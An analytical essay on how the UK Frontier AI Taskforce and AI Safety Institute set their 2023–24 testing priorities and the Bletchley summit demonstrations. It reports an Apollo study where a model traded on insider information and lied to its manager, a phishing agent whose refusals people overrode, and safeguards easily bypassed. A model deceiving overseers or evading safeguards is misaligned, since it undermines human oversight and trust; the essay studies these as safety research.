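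Coldicutt was right about the gap. Sunak called the papers a "stark warning", according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023). That phrase describes the passages on cybercrime much better than those on biology or loss of control. Coldicutt's criticism of the focus on long-term risk applies less to the taskforce, because its top priorities were dangers the British state was already defending against.

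### Did the papers guide the choice?

The papers were published too late to guide the taskforce. Officials were still working on the discussion paper 15 days after Hogarth appeared before the Lords. One of its footnotes gives 27 September as the date DeepMind's website was accessed.

The taskforce could have seen drafts or received private briefings before the papers were published. GO-Science started its research in April, two months before Hogarth's appointment. The assessment to 2025 forecasts "the next 18 months", which would fit a draft from July as well as one from October, and the intelligence assessments it used must have been older. Hogarth told the Lords about briefings on rising national security risks, which could have drawn on the same material. Van Someren, Bengio and Christiano were involved in both the papers and the taskforce, so ideas could have passed in either direction.

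Even if Hogarth saw early versions of the papers, they can't have determined the order of his priorities unless they differed considerably from the published ones. The published papers make a strong case for prioritising cyber and give a reason to worry about disinformation, but they make only a tentative case for biology.

The papers also did not record the taskforce's choice of first testing priorities. In the discussion paper, officials listed the risks in a different order from the taskforce. A draft summit communiqué described in Fortune (2023) showed that other parts of government had settled on the same two dangers as the taskforce by mid-October.

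The papers give better reasons for setting up the taskforce than for the order of its work. Officials wrote that safety testing was "ad-hoc", with no established standards, and that users often discovered abilities in a model that its developers' tests had missed. They also said that the government had little capacity to check models from the outside. These reasons for having a team of testers apply whatever it tests first.

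Officials volunteered in the papers that nobody knew whether a chatbot was more useful to an attacker than a search engine. They would probably have left this out if they had written the papers to defend Hogarth's earlier choice of biology, though the timing makes that motive possible, since the government published the papers just before Sunak's speech.

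## The Bletchley deadline and the demonstrations built for it

Sunak announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June 2023, 11 days before the government named Hogarth as chair, so the summit, unlike the October papers, could have influenced the taskforce's priorities. The taskforce prepared for the summit throughout its short existence. On the first day, 1 November, its researchers gave the delegates ten-minute demonstrations of what AI systems could do and how they could go wrong. The deadline explains a lot about how the researchers studied each risk, but much less about why they put biological attacks and cyberattacks first.

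### A narrow scope and a wider programme

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating almost any kind of harm from AI, but narrowed the summit to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, and its first example was a "bad actor" using new AI capabilities in biological attacks or cyberattacks. The other was loss of control over advanced systems.

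Officials added that they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias or mass automation. They thought other processes could deal with these better, such as the Council of Europe's work abroad and the government's own white paper on AI regulation at home. This division of labour is sensible if those processes are actually dealing with them. Lilian Edwards, professor of technology law at Newcastle University, said that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Her criticism is a good one about Britain but applies less to the work abroad, since the Council of Europe was negotiating the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

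The published dates don't support the idea that the taskforce took its priorities from the summit, although biology and cyber were prominent in both. Hogarth told the Lords on 12 September that these two risks came first, and the UK government first published the introduction setting out the summit's scope on 25 September. The five summit objectives it had published on 4 September mentioned only "the risks posed by frontier AI". Officials may have settled the scope in private before publishing it. Matt Clifford was working on both the summit and the taskforce, so both lists could have come out of the same conversations.

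*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the American think tank CSIS, credited the government with being precise about the summit's scope, but the government was less strict about the programme. The programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), released on 16 October, set aside part of the first day for four discussions of risk, covering misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. The last included bias, election disruption and inequality, and officials had said much of this was best left to other processes.

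Each of the taskforce's four demonstration areas matches one of these four discussions. The taskforce listed its areas two weeks after the programme came out, so it probably built the demonstrations to fit the discussions. That would explain why societal harm had the same standing as misuse at Bletchley even though it ranked lower in the taskforce's other work.

### How much time the taskforce had

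| Date in 2023 | Event | Time left before the summit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit | 21 weeks |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair | 19 weeks |
| 24 July | DSIT hires Trail of Bits to develop cyber tests | 14 weeks |
| 24 August | The government announces the date and venue | 10 weeks |
| 7 September | The taskforce announces its first six partners | 8 weeks |
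| 25 September | The government publishes the summit's scope | 5 weeks |
| 16 October | The government publishes the programme | 2 weeks |
| 30 October | The taskforce lists its four demonstration areas | 2 days |

The taskforce's deadline was the AI Safety Summit, but the date was not public for much of the summer. In June the UK Government promised only a summit "this autumn". In late August it announced the dates, 1 and 2 November, in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*.

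The Frontier AI Taskforce was still planning its experiments two weeks after that. It said on 7 September that David Krueger, a Cambridge machine learning researcher, would work with it "as it scopes its research programme in the run up to the summit". Trail of Bits was already working on cyber, so the taskforce seems to have known which dangers it cared about before it knew how it would study most of them. It also explicitly tied its partnerships with ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety to the weeks before the summit.

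Access to unreleased models was another problem. As late as 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that it had been working with the companies "to secure" this access, which suggests it didn't yet have everything it wanted. The research it later described mostly used models that were already public and did not visibly rely on the early access Sunak had promised.

### Cyberattacks, web search and a biology quiz

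The AI Safety Institute (2024) described the research behind the demonstrations in February 2024, three months after the summit. Its account covers four pieces of work on misuse.

Trail of Bits studied whether language models help a novice carry out a cyberattack. Its security experts divided an attack into stages, and each stage into small tasks such as finding a weakness in a program or getting stolen data out of a network. They compared a model's performance on each task with an expert's and gave the model a score. They concluded that there may be "a limited number of tasks" on which the models of the day could make a novice more capable, or at least faster.

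The experts scored the model, but this study had no baseline of people working without AI, so the scores don't measure how much the model would help a novice. A model that does a task half as well as an expert adds little if a novice with a search engine can do the same, but it could add a great deal if the novice would otherwise get nowhere.

AISI chose an odd example from this research. A model invented a convincing user for a simulated social media network, and AISI noted that it could produce thousands more with little effort. This task is closer to disinformation, which the taskforce ranked lower, than to breaking into a hospital's computers. Most novices can also make up a person, so the example is better evidence of the model's speed than of its skill.

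The comparison with web search came closer to measuring uplift. AISI found that in many cases a search engine and a language model gave people broadly the same information, though the model was sometimes faster. In some specific uses a model could also coach people and help them troubleshoot, which might give them an advantage over someone with only a search engine. But the models were often wrong, and AISI thought they might leave a novice worse off.

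This conclusion is modest and believable, and it fits RAND's finding that models made no clear difference to people planning a biological attack. However, AISI published no figures for the comparison and didn't describe the tasks or the people who did them, so outsiders can't judge how good the comparison was.

The most striking result came from AISI's own researchers, who looked at how language models from 2021 to 2023 did on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent in two years. A score of 60 per cent on 101 questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain a rise of 55 points.

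It's harder to say what that means for biological attacks. AISI didn't give a score for human experts, or for a student with a textbook, so 60 per cent could be impressive or mediocre. Knowing about microbes is also different from being able to grow them. The trend couldn't have lasted long, because at the same pace the models would have reached 100 per cent in about a year and a half. The questions would then have been useless for telling better models apart.

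Although biology was a joint top priority, the quiz produced the only quantitative biology result that AISI published from its summit work. The researchers may have shown ministers more than they could publish, since AISI withheld information that was sensitive for national security. None of the published results was identifiably about chemical weapons.

Faculty tested the safeguards on language models and found that people without much skill could get past them. Some harmful requests didn't trigger the safeguards at all. These findings were probably the most useful of the misuse results, because they didn't depend on guesses about novices or future models. They also made the others more worrying, since a company can't rely on safeguards to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge.

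### The bias tests

For the societal harm demonstrations, AISI began by repeating Bianchi and colleagues' experiment on image models, published in 2023. AISI's researchers used the same prompts on a wider range of newer models and took the first 12 images from each, so that they could not pick out the worst ones. The pictures had improved but still showed stereotypes. When prompted for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly people who weren't white.

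They designed the second test themselves. They wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model act as each teenager's friend, as some apps do, and recommend a career. Then they changed the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs to see whether that changed the advice.

It changed a lot in the example that AISI published, a teenager who liked French and history:

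| Parents | Diplomat | Historian |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 93% | 4% |
| Less affluent | 13% | 74% |

This was a better experiment than any in the published work on misuse. The teenager's interests stayed the same, so the difference in advice must have come from what the model was told about the parents. The researchers also chose a harm they could in principle measure in money, because careers pay differently. Many earlier bias tests had no such link to a person's life.

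In this demonstration, AISI published one striking profile but no average across all the profiles, so the typical gap may be much smaller. It also didn't report the effect on earnings. A real teenager might never mention their parents' jobs, and AISI said it wanted its later tests to reflect more closely how people use these systems.

### Agents that phish and trade

ARC Evals supplied a demonstration of an AI agent that tried to trick a volunteer university student into giving away his login details. The agent's only instruction was to steal the details. In one attempt it made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted an email to him. It then failed to finish setting up a fake university website and an email account to send the message from, and the website wasn't very convincing.

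This attempt went better than the one Kinniment and colleagues had described in detail, where the agent researched the wrong person. In their published tests, the four agents completed only 9 of 48 attempts at tasks, and all four failed at phishing. In the attempt Kinniment and colleagues described, people had to override the model's refusals ten times, about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. AISI wrote that the agent in its example needed little human intervention, but didn't say whether anyone had overridden refusals.

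AISI acknowledged that the agents regularly got stuck and weren't good enough at the job to fool people. But the example fits oddly in a presentation on loss of control, because the agent was doing what a person had told it to do. It better illustrates how a criminal might one day use an agent to do all the work.

Apollo Research's demonstration was a better fit. Its researchers had a language model manage a fictional company's share portfolio in a text-only simulation. The model could make trades and send emails, and it reported to a manager. It had information that insider trading (trading on confidential information) was illegal. One simulated employee warned it that the company might go bankrupt. Another told it about a coming merger that would sharply raise a certain company's share price.

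The model bought the shares about 70 per cent of the time. When the manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it often falsely denied it. In its private notepad, it wrote that it would be better not to admit to insider trading. Nobody had told it to break the law or deceive the manager.

In the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said he found it "a little bit soothing" that Apollo had needed to search a little before it found a scenario like this. He didn't think the model was plotting, and called the behaviour "more of an accident". But he also thought that it was not a big step from such models to ones whose deception would matter, and that honesty was harder to train into a model than helpfulness.

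Given Hobbhahn's point about searching, the 70 per cent is the chance that the model breaks the law once somebody has put it in this exact situation. The chance that an AI system in a real office would do so also depends on how often it gets into such situations, which nobody had measured. AISI similarly warned that the work was a single example and did not show how likely such behaviour would be in real use. But the work was convincing proof that a model could deceive its user without being instructed to, which was all Apollo needed to argue that somebody should test for deception.

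Redwood Research's demonstration, on oversight, suggested that people can't simply rely on weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

AISI held a session on the fourth area, unpredictable progress, but didn't publish a case study on it. The microbiology scores would have suited that session, though AISI gave only the first and last, so readers can't tell whether the models improved steadily, which people could have predicted, or in sudden leaps.

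### Demonstrations and evaluations

A demonstration shows that something can happen. One good case is enough, and choosing the clearest one isn't dishonest. An evaluation measures how often something happens or how well a system does it, so the tester has to choose the tasks beforehand, run all of them and count the failures. Starting a car on a cold morning while someone watches is a demonstration. To find out whether the car is reliable, you have to try it on many cold mornings and compare it with other cars.

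The phishing agent was plainly a demonstration. Apollo's trading agent was too, even though Apollo ran it many times and counted the results, because the researchers had searched for a scenario in which the model misbehaved. The career-advice test was closest to an evaluation.

AISI likewise wrote in February 2024 that the purpose of the summit material "was not to present robust evaluations research" but to show policymakers, academics, companies and civil society what current AI systems could do, and to hint at what the next ones might do.

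The taskforce had sounded more confident before the summit. On 30 October it promised "initial results" from a "cutting-edge research programme", and said it believed the demonstrations would be the most compelling and nuanced presentations of these risks by any government so far. The two descriptions don't quite contradict each other, because a presentation can be compelling without being robust research. But a minister who had read only the October one would probably have taken the numbers too seriously.

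AISI's February account could easily lead readers to make the same mistake. Straight after its warning, AISI claimed that the misuse research had produced "quantitative evidence" for four "key insights". The business technology site Verdict understandably reported the results as "findings" from the institute's initial research.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its first technical results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It assessed five publicly available models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and for the strength of their safeguards. Tests like these are less memorable than a demonstration of an AI trading stocks dishonestly, but a government can repeat them on the next model to see whether anything has changed.

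### What the delegates concluded

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each first-day discussion. The group on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. This conclusion goes further than the published evidence. The cyber study couldn't measure uplift, the biology result came from a quiz, and AISI published nothing on chemical weapons.

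The group on loss of control, which stayed closer to what its members had seen, concluded that current systems were fairly easy to control and generally failed when they had to plan over time, as the phishing agent had. Even so, it suggested that governments might need to consider restrictions on some frontier AI development, or even a pause.

The group on societal risks was the most alarmed, calling the risks from existing AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In its overall summary the next day, the UK government toned this down to suggestions of "an urgent threat". It said participants had recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing" risks, but left societal harms off that list. It also admitted that participants disagreed about which risks should come first.

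A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government said that attendees had been "informed by demonstrations" when they learned about the risks. The demonstrations probably did inform them, but it's doubtful that this changed their priorities much. The societal harm demonstration included the best-designed experiment, yet societal harms were the only one of the four areas missing from the list of pressing risks in the government's own summary. Two of the three listed areas had been the summit's official focus since September.

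In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that the summit had opened with demonstrations partly to prove that a government could build the technical ability to evaluate AI systems. He credited the demonstrations and the government's discussion paper with two results: the companies' agreement on testing, and the decision to turn the taskforce into a longer-term institute. The demonstrations at Bletchley on 1 November can't have prompted the second, because Sunak had announced the institute six days earlier, on 26 October. Ministers may still have been impressed by an early look at the work.

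### What the deadline changed

The deadline clearly affected the format. The researchers had ten minutes at a time to explain a technical subject to an audience that included ministers from around the world. In that time, it is easy to understand a teenager whose career advice depends on her parents' jobs or a trader who lies to his boss, but not a long table of scores on hacking tasks. Any team in that position would look for vivid cases, and Apollo had to search for its own.

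The deadline probably also made the taskforce rely more on partners. Outside organisations supplied all three demonstrations on autonomous systems that AISI described, and worked on the cyber and safeguards research. The work AISI credited to its own staff was mostly quick and needed few resources. Staff asked models questions about microbiology, repeated a published experiment on images, and wrote profiles of teenagers. With more time, a growing team could have built more of its own tests.

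Lack of time may also best explain why the cyber study had no baseline. To measure uplift properly, researchers have to recruit people, give some of them a model and wait while they work, as RAND did. Expert judgement is much faster. A second obstacle was that AISI was still developing its procedures for ethical oversight of research on human participants in February 2024, when it described rigorous uplift studies as something it wanted to do.

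The summit deadline does not explain the order of the risks well. It gave the taskforce a reason to choose quick projects, yet the taskforce put biology, which was slow to study, ahead of bias, which a few researchers could test for using only prompts.

The taskforce also kept its priorities after the deadline. In February 2024 the institute's misuse work under Hogarth still centred on cyber, biology and chemistry. This may partly be inertia, because by then the institute had staff and partners working on these subjects. But it had also doubled its number of partners since October and could have changed subjects if it had chosen biology and cyber only to impress visitors to Bletchley.

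The summit might still have influenced the choice through diplomacy. Sunak wanted both the United States and China to attend, and in late October the UK government described the summit's focus as the misuse of AI by "non-state actors". Terrorists and criminals are an easy subject for an international meeting because no government has to defend its own behaviour, as it might in a discussion of surveillance or election interference. This would have been a reason to favour misuse from June onwards, before the taskforce had chosen anything. But there's no evidence that anyone made this argument to Hogarth, and it applies just as well to chemical weapons, which the taskforce ranked below biology and cyber.

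## How the first choices became a written testing agenda

On 2 November 2023, the day the taskforce became an institute, DSIT published its first list of what Hogarth's team would test. On 9 February 2024 the institute published a revised version and, for the first time, gave criteria for what it had included. Hogarth had named cyber and biological threats by 7 September 2023, so the original choice came before both documents. In May 2024 the institute wrote that it had "crystallised our approach" in February. That description is fair, because the institute was mostly writing down work it had already begun, though a few things changed.

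### Four documents in five months

Hogarth described the Taskforce's work twice before November, but neither description was a list of tests. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), he named two threats and explained what each partner would do. The Taskforce's *second progress report* (2023) lists risks only in its programme for the Bletchley demonstrations. A gap in the first two columns below may therefore mean only that Hogarth had no reason to mention the subject.

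| Risk | 7 September 2023 | 30 October 2023 | 2 November 2023 | 9 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named as a threat | Named as a threat | Under dual-use capabilities | Misuse workstream |
| Biology | Named as a threat | Named as a threat | Under dual-use capabilities | Misuse workstream, with chemistry |
| Chemistry | – | – | Under dual-use capabilities | Misuse workstream, with biology |
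| Disinformation | – | – | Under dual-use capabilities | One example, within cyber |
| Persuasion | – | – | Under dual-use capabilities and societal impacts | Under autonomous systems |
| Societal harms | "Social evaluations" with a partner | Demonstration area | Own area | Own area |
| Safeguards | – | – | Own area, "system safety and security" | Own area |
| Loss of control | Partner with tests of autonomous replication | Demonstration area | Own area | Own area, "autonomous systems" |
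| Unpredictable progress | – | Demonstration area | – | – |

Cyber, biology, societal harms and autonomy appear every time in some form. But in both progress reports, Hogarth's only examples of how better models could increase a threat were cyber and biology.

Chemistry first appeared in November, when a DSIT paper listed "biological or chemical science" among the abilities that could help an attacker. Officials weren't yet consistent, because the paper's introduction gave chemical weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks as examples of misuse but left out biological weapons. By February the AI Safety Institute had put chemistry and biology into one workstream. It gave no separate reason for adding chemistry, so it seems more likely that it was widening the biology work than making a new judgement about risk.

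DSIT added safeguards to its list of tests and dropped unpredictable progress, which the taskforce had listed for Bletchley three days earlier. The change makes sense because a tester can try to break a model's safeguards in an afternoon, whereas people notice surprising progress by comparing several models over time. In the research with Faculty, even the more sophisticated methods of breaking safeguards took only a couple of hours.

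The placement of persuasion and disinformation changed the most. In November DSIT listed "human persuasion" and "large-scale disinformation campaigns" under dual-use capabilities, next to cybercrime and weapons acquisition. It also listed manipulation and persuasion under societal impacts, along with effects on democracy. In February AISI had only two misuse workstreams, and neither covered disinformation. The subject appeared only in one example from the cyber research, which involved an invented social media user.

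Persuasion reappeared late, under autonomous systems. On 5 February, Hogarth's *third progress report* (2024) described these as systems that might replicate, "deceive humans" and create more powerful models. Four days later, AISI had changed the second item to "persuade or deceive humans". In November, DSIT had treated persuasion partly as something a propagandist might use a model for, whereas AISI now treated it as something an AI system might do while acting on its own. An experiment on whether a model can change people's minds would help assess both risks, but the new agenda made nobody clearly responsible for the risk from propagandists.

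The societal impacts team might have taken on disinformation, since AISI planned to measure "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. But AISI described the team's subject as the "direct impact" of AI systems, such as how talking to one affects the user. Most victims of a disinformation campaign read the posts without ever talking to the model.

### From "loss of control" to "autonomous systems"

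When AISI renamed loss of control in February, it applied the new name retroactively, writing that the government's October discussion paper had set out three risk areas, "misuse, societal impacts, and autonomous systems". The paper's actual headings were societal harms, misuse and loss of control, in that order. The change also appeared outside the institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). That paper, published on 6 February, divided AI risk into societal harms, misuse risks and "autonomy risks".

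Neither AISI nor the department explained the change in these documents. The new name is less alarming, which may have appealed to ministers, and it suits a testing team better. Testers cannot observe loss of control in a laboratory, but autonomy is a property of a system that they can test by giving an agent a task and seeing how far it gets. They can do this without first settling whether such a system would ever turn against people.

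The category also changed slightly. A criminal's phishing agent is an autonomous system even if it does exactly what the criminal wants, so the new name describes it better than the old one. In November, DSIT had also wanted to test whether a system could adapt to "human attempts to intervene", such as a shutdown. AISI left this out of its February description, although it is probably the ability most closely tied to losing control.

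Still, this was mostly a relabelling. AISI wrote elsewhere in the February document about "loss of control from autonomous AI systems", and promised to test whether AI systems could replicate themselves and accelerate AI development. DSIT had included both in November.

### The criteria AISI gave

AISI wrote that it had settled its agenda after "engagement across industry and academia". The risks it chose had to be "both significant and plausible", and it had to be able to do the work itself or find a partner who could. It would focus its testing of models before release on areas where it would "add most value".

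AISI didn't explain how significant or plausible a risk had to be, what to do with a risk that met one criterion easily and another badly, or what gave AISI added value. The best explanation of its added value came in November, when DSIT wrote that only governments could run national security tests, because these required very sensitive knowledge. Donelan told the Lords committee that such tests could also have "legal ramifications for private actors". She gave no example, but a company might reasonably worry about breaking the law if its staff collected instructions for making a weapon in order to mark a model's answers.

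For societal impacts, DSIT planned to build on existing work by bodies such as the Turing Institute and Responsible AI UK. Neil Lawrence had accused the government of overlooking this kind of publicly funded research.

#### Chemical and biological misuse

Chemical and biological misuse easily counts as a significant risk, because a successful attack could kill a great many people. Whether it was also plausible depends on what AISI meant by "plausible". If AISI required someone to have shown that models helped attackers more than web search did, this risk would not have qualified, as officials had in effect conceded in October.

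It passes if the word means only that a model could believably help. That looser meaning suits an organisation whose job is to find out better, but nearly every risk that anybody took seriously would then pass, including loss of control.

This risk meets the remaining criteria more clearly. Few universities could get the secret knowledge needed to judge a model's advice on weapons, whereas AISI could ask colleagues elsewhere in government. Its partners RAND and Gryphon had worked on biology since 2023, and by February AISI had added FutureHouse, an American non-profit that builds AI tools for biological research.

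#### Large-scale disinformation

AI-assisted disinformation is a more plausible risk than an AI-assisted biological attack. In the October paper, officials wrote that there was "already some evidence" of AI-generated content helping disinformation campaigns. They also argued that the risk was significant because a high-impact event would become more likely if more people produced more disinformation. But the harm from any one campaign is hard to measure, and it would rarely be as sudden or as deadly as a biological attack. Whether disinformation belonged on the agenda therefore depended on whether "significant" meant only risks that could kill thousands of people or also covered harms such as a stolen election.

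AISI could have argued that other parts of government were already dealing with election interference. On 6 February the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology classed it as misuse and listed the existing measures against it. The Defending Democracy Taskforce brought together government, the intelligence agencies and industry to reduce foreign interference. The Online Safety Act put duties on internet companies, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, had to make the public more aware of disinformation.

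This argument is weaker than it looks. In the same document, officials listed other defences against biological attacks, including a refreshed Biological Security Strategy and plans to screen orders of synthetic DNA, yet AISI still tested models for biological risks. The election measures deal with posts, advertisers and websites, and none involves testing a model before its release, so such testing by AISI might have added a lot. AISI also kept bias on its agenda even though many others were studying it.

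A better reason for leaving out disinformation, which AISI didn't give, would be that a government can't learn much about it by testing a model before release. People already struggled to tell a 2020 model's text from human writing, so a test of whether a new model can write convincing lies would probably give the same result every time. The harm depends more on who spreads the lies and who believes them, which researchers can study only once people are using the model. DSIT had recognised this problem in November, when it expected to do some of its societal evaluations after release, using incident reports and usage data. But a test of personalised persuasion before release could still show differences between models.

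It is also not clear that AISI lacked the staff to work on disinformation. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, had just joined to lead the societal impacts work, with behavioural and social scientists on his team. Reasonable officials could have disagreed about whether disinformation met the February criteria.

The requirement for capability also favoured the priorities the taskforce had already chosen. AISI had partners in biology partly because Hogarth had made biology a priority the previous summer. AISI didn't apply the requirement very strictly, since in February it was still advertising for someone to lead its cyber team. The criteria fit the original order of priorities, but they would also have fit several other orders.

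### What a test result could mean

AISI planned to begin with automated sets of questions, which cover many topics in little depth. Experts would use the answers to decide where to concentrate when they interacted with the model to try to draw out dangerous abilities. AISI also wanted to run uplift studies on the most important subjects, and to test agents that could browse the web and carry out longer plans.

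AISI couldn't test every model, so it would pick those it thought most likely to be dangerous. It would judge this mainly by how much computing power a company had used to train a model and how widely available the model would be. AISI admitted that it wanted better measures. Computing power is a poor guide to the risk from specialised biology software, which may be dangerous without being large, and DSIT had put such software within the institute's scope.

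Passing all of these tests would not certify a model as safe, because AISI's tests were not "comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". AISI also didn't guarantee that its feedback to companies was accurate.

Some of that is ordinary legal caution, but it is also hard to show by testing that a model lacks an ability. If a tester gets a model to give correct instructions for making a toxin, the model can do it, but if the tester fails, the model may not know how, or somebody may find a better prompt a month later. DSIT had warned in November that evaluators might underestimate a system's abilities, and that tests might be unable to show that safeguards worked. A government therefore learns more from a worrying result than from a reassuring one. This fits the institute's description of its tests as "an early warning system" and a "secondary check".

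Outsiders could learn even less from a reassuring result, because AISI kept its methods confidential and planned to publish only some of its findings. AISI had good reason for this secrecy, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But DSIT had complained in November that nobody outside the big AI companies could verify the companies' own test results. The public was now in much the same position with AISI's tests, and had to trust that its staff had tried hard enough.

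### More than misuse and autonomy

Short accounts of this history often reduce the taskforce's choices to misuse and autonomy. The summit's official focus on misuse and loss of control probably encouraged this, as did the institute's change of name in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the government's statement that the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and quoted Hogarth as saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". Ten days after announcing the change, Kyle (2025), Donelan's successor as Technology Secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

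Hogarth was right about the emphasis, since he had told the Lords in 2023 that national security came first. But both written lists also included societal impacts and safeguards. The Center for AI Safety, one of the taskforce's partners, accurately described the November list in that month's newsletter, *National Institutions for AI Safety*, which named misuse, societal impacts, system safety and security, and loss of control.

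The word "security" had also changed meaning. In November 2023, DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft or disruption. It classed harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, as a safety issue, and explicitly included psychological, social and economic harm. Most of what Kyle called security in 2025 would have been safety under those definitions.

The societal work was on the list and also had senior staff. The taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023. She left within about three months, but AISI appointed Summerfield as a research director to lead the societal work. It was probably a smaller effort than the work on misuse, though AISI didn't publish how it divided its researchers' time.

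The AI Security Institute later treated persuasion as a separate risk from autonomous systems. techUK (2025), a trade association, wrote in May 2025 that the institute was investigating how AI might influence or manipulate people's opinions. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists "Human Influence" and "Societal Resilience" among six areas of risk. By then the institute had also changed its criteria and no longer required a risk to be "plausible". It looked for risks that could cause "severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI made particularly worse, and that a government-backed organisation was best placed to reduce.

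## Outside explanations of why these risks came first

Outsiders began offering their own explanations for the taskforce's priorities almost as soon as Hogarth announced them. By the end of October 2023, journalists had pointed to a network of effective altruists around the taskforce, and campaigners had accused the government of letting AI companies set its agenda and neglecting people AI was already harming. All of these explanations have some evidence behind them, but they mostly concern why the government became so interested in the dangers of frontier AI during 2023. Even if they are right about that, they do not necessarily explain why biology and cyber came first.

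### Effective altruists around the taskforce

On 14 September 2023, two days after Hogarth appeared before the Lords, Politico ran a story headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". "Doomers" is an unfriendly name for people who think AI could wipe out humanity. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Some of its members have concluded that they can do the most good by preventing human extinction.

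Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (30 October 2023) drew on research by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, to make a detailed case, much of it about money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, gave $30 million to OpenAI. Paul Christiano, later a member of the taskforce's board, was then working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center, from which the taskforce's partner ARC Evals took its name. Byline Times also reported that David Krueger, who was helping the taskforce plan its research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies, but it didn't say what the money was for.

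The taskforce had many such connections for a small team, and they help explain why it worked on autonomy at all and why it chose some of its partners. But a network worried mainly about loss of control would be expected to put that risk first, and the taskforce ranked autonomy below biology and cyber. Hogarth also fits the theory poorly. He had published his essay on "God-like AI" two months before his appointment, so he was already worried about loss of control, but he still started with misuse.

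Effective altruists have also long worried about engineered pandemics, so a more careful version of the theory would predict biology as well as autonomy. It still wouldn't predict cyber, the priority with the earliest evidence of paid work. Byline Times examined the backgrounds of Christiano, Krueger, Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio, but didn't discuss the three national security officials on the same board. The officials' influence would explain cyber much better, although the taskforce announced them only in September, after the cyber work had begun.

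Most of the payments also date from 2016 to 2022. They are evidence of who knew and trusted whom, but not of what anyone advised Hogarth to do in the summer of 2023.

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, made a broader argument in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It said that effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority) receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. If so, this would help explain why a government in a hurry found people who had already built tests for autonomy, but not why it then put autonomy second.

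### What AI companies stood to gain

Critics made two charges about the big AI companies, and Byline Times made both. One was that talk of future dangers distracted people from what the companies were already doing wrong. The other was that this talk would lead to rules only the biggest companies could afford to follow.

It cited Clifford's role as co-founder of Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start technology companies. The firm raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. Bengio's research institute in Montreal, Mila, had received $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016. Academics and campaigners made the charge more generally at the summit and afterwards. Peta Masters, in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that leading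 developers had an interest in mystifying people outside the field. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told ministers and company executives at Bletchley that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

If the companies had wanted a distraction, it would have made sense to steer the taskforce towards remote dangers that didn't reflect badly on any existing product. Loss of control fits that description fairly well, but misuse doesn't, because the taskforce tested models that the public could already use and found that people without much skill could get past the safeguards.

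The charge about expensive rules has a similar problem, since Sunak declined to legislate and the institute couldn't block a release. But companies that keep their models closed had a less obvious reason to welcome a focus on misuse. Some competitors publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards. Google DeepMind told the Lords committee that once a model is openly available, the spread of its capabilities is "irreversible". The risk of biological attacks and cyberattacks is a good argument for restricting open models, and such restrictions would help companies that sell access to closed ones. This version of the company theory does predict the taskforce's top two priorities.

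But there's little evidence that this motive had any effect. No published record suggests that a company asked the taskforce to start with misuse, and in April 2024 the government was still calling openness "critical to scientific progress". Some of the critics also had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, warned the committee about a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims of risk. The peers pointed out that some organisations may gain from emphasising risks and others from playing them down.

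In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also examined Hogarth's financial interests, noting that he and his investment platform had invested extensively in companies connected with his new job. After questioning him in public and DSIT's Permanent Secretary in private, the committee found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. It was less happy with the secrecy, because DSIT had set no deadline for confirming publicly that he had dealt with the conflicts. It asked for such a statement within six months of any similar appointment.

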